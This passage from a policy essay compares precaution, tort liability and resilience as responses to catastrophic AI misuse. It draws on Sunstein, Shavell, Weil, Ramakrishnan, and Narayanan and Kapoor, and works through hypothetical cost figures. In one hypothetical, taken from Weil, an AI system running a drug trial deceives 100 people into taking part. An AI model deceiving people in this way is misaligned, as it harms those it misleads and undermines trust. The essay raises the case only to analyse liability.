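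*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies Sunstein's principle to AI. The paper is about human extinction after a loss of control, but much of its legal argument would also apply to misuse. Druzin and his colleagues argue that precaution has spread from environmental treaties into public health and other fields, and is now a general principle of international law. They say it applies even when scientists dispute whether a threat exists at all, as they do with extinction by AI, and they conclude that states have a duty to regulate. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence that many experts share the worry, but their opinions can't replace data on how often such catastrophes happen.

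The law is less settled than this argument requires. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues report both rulings and concede that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. They still favour it for AI because they think developers should understand the dangers of their products before selling them.

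Druzin and colleagues use Sunstein mainly to answer critics such as John McGinnis, a law professor who opposes regulating AI now to reduce existential risk. McGinnis argues that AI's large benefits are certain while experts disagree about the threat, and he would postpone such regulation until regulators know more. He cites Sunstein's criticism of precaution to support his position. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown.

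Some advocates of preventive regulation would keep AI products off the market until the possible harms are fully understood. They are right about Sunstein, but his exception supports less than they want. Nobody fully understands these harms, so in practice the rule would be an indefinite ban, an extraordinary burden by almost any measure. Sunstein's principle better supports something like the testing law.

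### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act. Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends a good deal on which mistake a government can undo.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, contrasts two policies, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". Waiting is often sensible, because knowledge grows and precautions may become cheaper, but it works badly if the harm done in the meantime is irreversible. Sunstein borrows the idea of an option from finance. An investor might buy land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today, because owning the land lets her mine it if costs fall. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should likewise buy an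 "option" to prevent it later.

Suppose a legislator voting on the testing law thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the yearly risk of an attack is 1 in 100, as the worried adviser believes, and a 4 in 5 chance that it is 1 in 10,000. On these beliefs the law loses an expected $376 million a year, so she would vote against it if she considered only next year. But suppose research will show which figure is right after five years, and she also cares about the ten years after that.

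If the legislature adopts the law now, it loses about $1.9 billion on average during the first five years. It then repeals the law if the danger turns out to be small and keeps it if the danger turns out to be large, which has a 1 in 5 chance. Keeping the law gains $2 billion a year for ten years, or $20 billion. A 1 in 5 chance of gaining $20 billion is worth $4 billion on average, so adopting the law now comes out about $2.1 billion ahead of never adopting it.

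This is a reason to act now only if waiting would remove the option of acting later. If the law would work just as well in year six, the legislature could wait, save the $1.9 billion, and still collect the $4 billion. Open-weight models are the clearest case where a later law would work less well, because it could not recall the copies already released. Waiting is less risky with a model that stays on its developer's own computers.

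The legislature must also be able to repeal the law. If it could not, the expected loss over all 15 years would be about $5.6 billion. Laws are often hard to repeal once officials and companies have organised their work around them. An expiry date would help to keep repeal possible.

Some supporters of precaution reply that waiting for evidence can be fatal. Druzin and colleagues quote a diplomat who argued for small island states in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." That is a good answer to anyone who wants to see an attack before acting. But researchers can learn something about the danger without an attack, by testing models and running laboratory trials. A testing law would produce some of this evidence, so a government can act and learn at the same time.

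Precaution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. A medicine that arrives five years late can't help the people who died waiting for it.

The table gives the verdict of each rule on the testing law.

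| Rule of choice | Verdict on the testing law | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | For it, if the average estimate is above 1 in 300 | Averaging the same estimates differently |
| Maximin, applied to outcomes | Against it | A law that made the attack impossible |
| Maximin, applied to estimates | For it | Good reason to dismiss every estimate above 1 in 300 |
| Weak precaution | Allows it | A cheaper way to get the same 30% cut |
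| Strong precaution | Too lenient | Proof that the models are safe |
| Anti-Catastrophe Principle | Probably for it | A much higher cost |
| Option value | For it, if waiting closes off the choice | A law that would work just as well later |

Much of the disagreement comes from how people treat the range for the yearly chance of catastrophe, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. They can average the range, use only the top of it, or ignore it. Better evidence would resolve some of the disagreement. If researchers showed that the chance was close to 1 in 100, supporters of expected value and of Sunstein's principle would all favor the law. Strict followers of maximin would still oppose it, which is a good reason to doubt that strict maximin suits laws of this kind.

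### Objections

Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because it is paralysing. Every option carries some risk of serious harm, so the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between", as he wrote in *Laws of Fear*. Releasing a model might help a terrorist, but withholding it might delay a vaccine or leave flaws in hospital software for criminals to find, and licensing developers might concentrate power in a few companies. Nobody can prove that any of these options is safe, so a government that applied strong precaution literally could not choose any of them.

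This objection doesn't apply to the weak form, because the weak form only rules out one bad argument. It doesn't apply to the Anti-Catastrophe Principle either, because that principle compares the worst outcomes on both sides. But the comparison is a rough kind of cost-benefit analysis, and it can't decide between the two sides when their worst outcomes are equally terrible. Someone who thinks AI is our best hope against a natural pandemic will see a catastrophe on either side, and will have to go back to arguing about probabilities.

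Others object that if the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny probability can justify anything. If the loss in the testing example rises from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, which is several years of world output, the law breaks even at a chance of 1 in 300,000. If the loss is human extinction, and the lives of all future generations count, almost any probability above zero would justify the law. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

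Gardiner's requirement of realistic outcomes is a partial answer. Supporters of a law should be able to describe believable steps by which the harm would come about. Reasoning from tiny probabilities also works in both directions, since there is some tiny chance that the law would block a model that would have saved humanity. For misuse, the better answer is that the case for action does not need tiny probabilities. The range in the example starts at 1 in 10,000, and people routinely insure against events about that unlikely. A critic may say that the real figure is 1 in 10 million, which would make the testing law a waste of money. To refute the critic, supporters need evidence about what models enable attackers to do, because describing a bigger catastrophe would not show that the figure is wrong.

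The last objection is that precaution can kill people, for example by delaying cures. Nobody has measured this for AI, but economists have measured a similar effect in Japan, which stopped all nuclear power production within 14 months of the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates how many deaths resulted from the halt.

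The economists first looked at electricity prices. When Japan replaced its nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, prices rose by around 10% in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to 40% in regions that had relied on it. Because Japan regulated household electricity markets closely, these differences reflected the cost of supply and not local demand, which gave the economists something close to a natural experiment.

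The economists then compared electricity consumption before and after the price rises, for example in Tokyo in January 2011 and January 2012. People cut their use one or two months after prices went up, and cut it most in winter. Finally, the economists found that very cold weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive.

In a 2020 summary, Neidell and colleagues estimate that the halt caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. These cities hold 28% of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. The evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to cause 130 eventually. The economists conclude that the halt has probably killed more people than the accident.

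The deaths caused by stopping the other reactors should be compared with the deaths from any further accident that the halt might have prevented, since it could not save anyone from the accident that had already happened. On these figures, the halt would have saved lives over the four years only if it had prevented more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima, which is hard to believe. The risk of a much deadlier accident would change this conclusion only if such an accident were likely enough, and its likelihood is uncertain.

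It is also unclear how much of the harm came from prices. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the Japanese government's campaigns to save electricity. They too found extra deaths, but particularly on extremely hot days, when people used less air conditioning, and they found that most of the drop in consumption came from non-monetary incentives. Neidell and colleagues had found only small effects from heat. If He and Tanaka are right, some of the deaths came from the way Japan managed the shortage. The final version of Neidell and colleagues' study, published in 2021, replaces the precautionary principle in its title with the "unintended effects" of halting nuclear power. The new title is more accurate, since weak precaution would not have required Japan to stop every reactor.

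Testing a model before release is much less drastic than turning off a country's nuclear plants, but even a short delay can lead to deaths. Suppose that each year the testing law delays one medicine by a month, and that each medicine would save 1,200 lives a year. The delays would then lead to 100 deaths a year. At $10 million each, these deaths add $1 billion to the yearly cost of the law and raise the break-even chance of an attack from 1 in 300 to 1 in 150. A legislature could reduce this cost by reserving the heaviest duties for models found in testing to have a dangerous ability. The delayed medicine is as hypothetical as the attack, because nobody yet knows which medicines a testing law would delay, or for how long. McGinnis nevertheless treats the benefits of AI as certain and the threat as speculative.

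## The case for relying on liability

A legislature that adopts a testing law has to estimate the chance of an attack and decide that testing is the right precaution against it. Under liability, the developer makes both judgments, so the government does not need to know which safeguards work or which medicines they might delay.

### How liability deters

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the reasoning in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm can spend an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, although each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the accident would do harm *h*, the average cost to society is

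*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The total cost to society of care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent only one dollar of expected harm. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it does will stop spending on care at the same point, because it bears both costs.

The $5 million filter in the earlier example was worth buying because it cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion judgment from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A second filter that cost another $5 million a year and cut the chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250 would reduce expected judgments by only $2 million a year. A fully liable developer would not buy it, and society would be better off without it too.

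A regulator would have to find this stopping point for every developer. In Shavell's model the regulator can't see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. Even the best single standard makes the safer firms spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies this reasoning to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Weil adds that regulators are good at making companies adopt existing safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so he puts great weight on giving developers a reason to find out how.

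### Who knows, who can pay, who gets sued, and what it costs

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984), Shavell argued that whether liability or regulation is the better tool depends on four things: whether the government or the injurer knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

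When a man cuts down a tree and it falls on his neighbour's garage, he knows more about the tree than any agency could, he can probably afford the repair, and there is no doubt about who did it. Governments therefore leave such accidents to the courts. They regulate dams because a collapse can do more damage than the owner could ever pay for, and they regulate workplace carcinogens because a worker with lung cancer may never know whether his workplace caused it.

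Developers know far more than officials do about what their models can do and what their safeguards cost, which favors liability. But the risk of catastrophic misuse also depends on who wants to carry out an attack and what is stopping them, and intelligence agencies may know more about that than developers do and be unable to share it. In an extension of his model, Shavell shows that the case for regulation is stronger when the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. It is also stronger when firms pose similar risks, since one standard then suits most of them. There are few frontier developers, but those that publish their models pose different risks from those that don't.

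No attacker could pay for the damage caused by an epidemic, and a suicidal attacker has little reason to fear a lawsuit or prison. To be effective, liability therefore has to fall on the developer, who may not have enough assets to pay either.

Victims also have to connect the attack to the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a woman's bank password. She may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. Investigators would face the same difficulty if a bioterrorist wiped his laptop and then died. If they did identify the model, the victims might still have to prove in court that he would have failed without it.

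A court might decide that the developer is not responsible for a stranger's crime. American courts tend not to hold a company liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. AI developers would find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen these crimes, because many have publicly warned about them. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

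Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a regulator has to inspect companies every year. Shavell considers this an underlying advantage of liability, but it is a small one when the harm is a catastrophe. An agency that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 0.01 percentage points.

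### When the developer can't pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined injurers who can't fully pay what a court orders. Suppose a firm has assets *y*, and victims of an accident sue with probability *q*. The firm then chooses its spending on care to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

A loss greater than *y* is no worse for the firm than a loss of *y*, so it takes too little care.

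Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution saves society $5 billion and costs $2 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected saving is 0.5% of that, or $0.5 billion. A developer that cared only about its own money would not take the precaution. If it also thought there was an even chance that nobody would trace the catastrophe to its model, its expected saving would fall to $0.25 billion.

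This precaution would be worth buying only for a developer with more than $400 billion in assets. The largest technology companies have market values well above that, so the problem is less severe for them than for a start-up. But much of a company's market value reflects investors' expectations of future profits, which would shrink quickly if the company were to blame for a disaster. A worse catastrophe would also put the largest companies in the same position as smaller ones.

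In 2024, Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers to oppose a bill on frontier models as it then stood. It asked them to focus on deterrence, by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than on enforcement before any harm occurred. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema, broadly agreed about deterrence but replied that a company whose product had killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated anyone properly, and that nobody could sue after human extinction.

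### Weil's proposal

Weil's solution has three parts, and the first is strict liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful, whereas under the ordinary rule of negligence the injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts or legislatures to add developing frontier AI. He argues that a developer that runs all the usual tests would probably escape a negligence claim if someone got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

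Secondly, the law would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or it raised enough capital to cover the losses itself. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. He wants the insurer involved because it is likely to be more cautious than a company that believes in its own product. The developer would also start paying for the risk as soon as it released the model.

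Insurance has limits too, so the third part of Weil's proposal deals with uninsurable harm. He proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of such harm early, when a near miss occurs. A near miss is an incident whose harm the developer can pay for, but which could easily have been a catastrophe. The court would award the victims compensation and add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

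In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post written for a technical audience, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* due to one plaintiff:

*S* = *N* × (*c* ÷ *C*) × (*e* ÷ *E*).

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the model. The plaintiff's compensation is *c*, and *C* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. *E* is the average of *e* over all the compensable harms.

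Suppose a model creates $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm and has a 10% chance of causing a related near miss, in which the victims would lose $50 million. The expected compensable harm *C* is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. If the near miss happens, the victims' actual losses are ten times *C*. If the near miss is related to the catastrophe to an average degree, they therefore receive ten times the expected uninsurable harm, or $10 billion, in punitive damages. Before release, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying that $10 billion, so its expected punitive damages are $1 billion, the same as the expected uninsurable harm.

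Weil's best-known illustration does not adjust damages for the probability of the near miss that leads to them. An AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages. These awards total the right amount only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the awards would need to be ten times larger.

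Under the full formula, the developer that declined the $2 billion precaution would take it. This assumes that the whole $1 trillion loss is uninsurable and, as before, that a near miss has a 10% chance of happening. Without the precaution, a near miss would cost the developer $100 billion in punitive damages, which is everything it has. With the precaution, it would cost $50 billion. The precaution would therefore cut the developer's expected punitive damages from $10 billion to $5 billion, saving more than the $2 billion it costs.

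Courts are unlikely to adopt this on their own. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the compensation, whereas the punitive damages in Weil's drug trial example are 200 times the compensation. He also knows of no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he concludes that legislation is the more likely route. Legislation would also let developers know the rules before the first case, which matters because liability deters them only if they expect it.

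### The critics

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They would rely on it until the United States has proper regulation, and use it to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. One of the colleagues, Anderljung, was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed standards and licences for frontier models.

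Van der Merwe and colleagues object that liability influences a company through the company's own estimate of its risks. If several developers build similar models, the one that most underestimates the danger will be the most eager to release. Weil relies on insurers to correct this. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers can, because they usually insist on a cap on what they might pay and may be unable to price a risk of such uncertain size. Some scholars also think insurers are worse at supervising their customers than people suppose. If an insurer consulted the legislature's advisers from the testing-law example, they would put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The fair premium for $100 billion of cover would then be between $10 million and $1 billion a year. If every insurer refused out of caution, Weil's rule would in effect ban releases by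 any company that couldn't cover the losses itself.

Juries would have the same difficulty with *N*. For a $1 trillion attack, the advisers' range puts *N* between $100 million and $10 billion. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the punitive damages would be between $1 billion and $100 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, which is right. He also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make the estimate because it has seen how the system failed. This is hard to reconcile with his formula, in which *N* is what a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand, and with his own statement that experts should not revise the probabilities behind that estimate in response to a near miss.

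Another disagreement is about innovation. Suppose releasing a model would bring the public $10 billion of benefits, with $1 billion of that going to the developer, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it. Weil would keep the liability and subsidise the benefits through grants or prizes. That works if officials can tell which models deserve a subsidy, but this requires the kind of knowledge that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

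Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of the three critics, developed the case for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that strict liability gives a company worse incentives than negligence when the harm would bankrupt it. For example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion might choose between a release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it took reasonable care and owes nothing.

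The same reasoning applies to the $2 billion precaution. If taking it would clear the developer of negligence, the developer would avoid its whole expected loss of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion). That is twice what it would save under strict liability, so a negligence rule would lead it to buy a precaution costing $0.8 billion, while strict liability would not. But neither rule would lead it to spend $2 billion, so neither would produce the level of care that society needs.

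Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask only whether someone was careful in doing a dangerous thing, not whether they should have done it at all. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, not whether his trip was necessary. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can and do ask whether a product should have been sold at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The decision shows that releasing a product can be negligent in itself. A frontier model is a harder case because nearly everyone who uses it does so without causing harm.

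Ramakrishnan worries most that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. A company that tests whether its model can help with pathogens creates records that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. Strict liability would not remove this disincentive, because evidence of bad behaviour would still tend to increase what the company pays. Weil's punitive damages might make the problem worse, since the developer's own tests would be the best evidence about *N*. His formula allows for what a developer should have known as well as what it knew, but a jury can't easily work out what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

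Liability can also encourage riskier releases. A developer that runs its own model can keep logs that may connect it to a crime. If it publishes the model's parameters instead, it can no longer monitor misuse, and victims lose evidence they could have used against it. Ramakrishnan notes that a negligence rule at least gives the developer a reason not to choose the riskier release carelessly. He concludes that rules under which officials or neutral experts check how developers investigate their risks are "urgently required".

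### Catastrophes without a near miss

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that the punitive damages in his plan can't deter a catastrophe that is unlikely to come with smaller warnings. According to the Noema essay, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most that a developer and its insurers could pay, but only ten times as large if there are ten near misses.

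The $100 billion developer was exactly at this limit, because its near misses were ten times as likely as the $1 trillion catastrophe. If they had been only five times as likely, the formula would have required $200 billion in damages, half of which the developer could have paid. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they approve medicines.

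Weil's main example of a near miss is a system that deceives people on its own initiative. Misuse fits his argument less well, at least in biology. If police arrest a man with a half-grown culture in his garage, nobody is ill, so nobody can sue the AI developer, however close the man came to an attack. If a release made five people ill, they could sue, but the first successful attack might be larger. Cyberattacks suit Weil's argument better, since criminals carry out many of them and most do limited damage.

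Developers might also prevent near misses but neglect the catastrophe. A company could block the clumsy requests of amateurs, who cause small incidents, and do little about a patient expert. The last fraction in Weil's formula addresses this by reducing the damages for incidents that have little connection with the larger risk. This works only if juries can estimate that connection.

Weil lists other gaps. Safety research helps every developer, including those that did not pay for it, so companies will do too little of it even if they are liable for their own harms. A developer might move to a country with weaker rules and keep few assets where its victims live. Governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits, and officials care more about politics than about damages. A company may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, so Weil accepts that frontier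 models may need some prescriptive security rules and direct government help.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's model allows regulation and liability to be used together. If firms must meet a safety standard and also pay for harm, the standard can usually be lower than it would be without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), the published version, calls joint use "generally socially advantageous".

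His numerical example shows how this depends on the firms' ability to pay. Each firm might cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If there is no liability, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard when used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
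| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the last case, liability is so weak that no firm does more than the standard requires, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Catastrophic misuse is probably closer to this case than to the others. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, and the victims might never find out which developer was responsible. Shavell's general result in favour of using liability and regulation together therefore supports liability less here than it seems to.

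Liability is still worth keeping. The model assumes that the regulator sets the best standard it can, but real regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the influence of the companies they supervise. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent smaller harms that they could pay for, which may require some of the same safeguards as preventing a catastrophe.

A country with both regulation and liability must decide whether a developer that obeyed the rules can still be held liable. American courts by default treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits stops firms from doing useful things. They would let compliance reduce penalties in some situations and rule out liability in others. Van der Merwe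 and colleagues warn that such protection would remove a developer's reason to do more than the rules require, at a time when knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a way to get some of the benefits of both liability and regulation without a new regulator. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common in an industry, so the paper argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force. It proposes that developers document how they manage risk, which would also give courts something to judge them against. Unless the law requires these documents, though, a developer that fears lawsuits has the reason Ramakrishnan gives for not writing them.

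Legislators have so far been more concerned with everyday harms than with catastrophes. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill of 2025, would let people sue developers under rules like those for defective products. A California law of the same year stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. That law will rarely matter when a human criminal directed the system. Many of the first lawsuits against developers concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these cases. The families knew which chatbot their relative had used, and the companies could afford to pay them.

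## The case for strengthening defences instead of restricting models

Unlike liability, defences do not depend on tracing an attack to a developer that can pay for it. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from intruders whether they use a frontier model, an open-weight model or their own skill.

The fullest case for putting resilience first is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that attackers need not wait for companies to adopt AI, so slow adoption would not necessarily delay misuse. Their argument about misuse depends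 on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on what governments do to help the defenders.

Some advocates of stronger defences think precaution suits AI poorly because nobody can establish a model's risks well enough before people start using it. They think liability is a better approach, but worry that it would be hard to prove what caused a harm.

### What a model can't see

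Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on its context, which the model often lacks. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a company by phishing, which means tricking an employee with a fake message. He uses AI to scan social media profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the request for the email doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud. The developer therefore can't make the model refuse the criminal without also obstructing honest users.

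A model could better judge whether a request is harmful if it knew more about the user, but it would need a great deal of personal data, which thieves could steal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that better training will solve the problem. They still want developers to train models to refuse harmful requests, since refusals slow down casual attackers. But they would put the main defences where attacks arrive: email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and training for staff. Against biological weapons, they would concentrate on the points where an attacker has to buy materials.

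This argument is stronger for phishing than for biology. A criminal may need only one email, while someone making a pathogen might ask for help over several months. A developer that runs its own model can review the account's whole history, not just the latest question. It may still be unable to tell a terrorist from a vaccine researcher, but it has much more evidence than the model in the phishing example.

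### What restriction costs

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences to build models or bans on open-weight models. They call this policy "nonproliferation" and compare it with the control of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and inspection even with a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. AI has no real equivalent. The main techniques are public and training costs keep falling, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict more and more people.

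Restriction can also leave society brittle. If the main protection is that few people have a capability, one theft or a cheaper way to train models removes it. In an invented example, half of all would-be attackers use models covered by a safeguards law, and the safeguards stop 60% of that half, or 30% of all attackers. If equally capable open-weight models appear and only one attacker in ten still uses a covered model, the same safeguards stop 6%. A check on DNA orders that stopped 30% of attackers before would still stop 30%, as long as the new models do not help people get past it.

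Relying on a few AI models or companies creates a further weakness. When most computers ran Microsoft Windows, a single worm could spread through a large share of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar trouble if thousands of products depend on the same few AI models. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers can study them closely.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restricting models on grounds of liberty. In their later essay, they call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm is demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. They recall that American officials once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and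 encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

In the testing-law example, the advisers' estimates differed by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor would not average them, because they think such estimates have no sound basis. They prefer policies that help whichever adviser is right. Resilience has that advantage, but a government still needs some estimate of the risk. Whether it should spend $100 million or $10 billion on disease surveillance depends partly on how likely an attack is.

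Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people could misuse AI to cause thousands or millions of deaths. But she thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and she prefers resilience.

This position is compatible with some duties on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree much more with supporters of licences or a ban on open-weight models than with supporters of a modest disclosure law.

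### Measuring marginal risk

To show that an open-weight model is dangerous, it is not enough to show that it can answer a dangerous question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out what such a model adds:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
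3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied these steps to the automated search for software flaws. The attackers might be lone hackers, small groups or states. They already had free kits for testing break-ins and "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. In early 2024 the paper reported no known evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. Defenders could also use the models to search their own systems, to which they had better access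 than any outsider. The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low.

Their sixth step is now the most important. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved enormously since then, and the 2025 break-in described earlier shows that attackers use them, so the 2024 conclusion can't settle the question today. But the attacker used a developer's own closed models, so the break-in is also a reason not to assume that closed models are safe.

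One biological threat is that someone with some laboratory training could make a known virus from DNA ordered online. This threat is older than chatbots, since scientists published methods for reconstructing viruses from DNA more than 20 years ago. Biological attacks have been rare. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that attributes only 0.02% of past terrorist attacks to biological agents. Existing defences include security checks on laboratories and screening by DNA sellers, though the 1918 influenza orders that Amodei cited suggest the screening was weak.

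The evidence on the fourth step has changed. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. FAI's open letter to Congress, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), reports that by June 2026 models were outperforming virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The letter still calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Only trials with people, not tests of question answering, can measure whether models help a novice succeed in a laboratory.

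On the fifth step, governments can tighten screening, but they can't protect people from a new virus as quickly as a company can repair its software. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. The argument depends mainly on laboratory skill remaining hard to acquire. If models turn out to teach it well, or if automated laboratories do more of the work, the marginal risk could rise quickly.

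Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven studies of misuse they examined left the analysis incomplete. The study of biological risk omitted four of the six steps in the analysis. They added that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but meant that they had not shown that open models increased the risk. Some of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but a critic of open models could use the same six steps.

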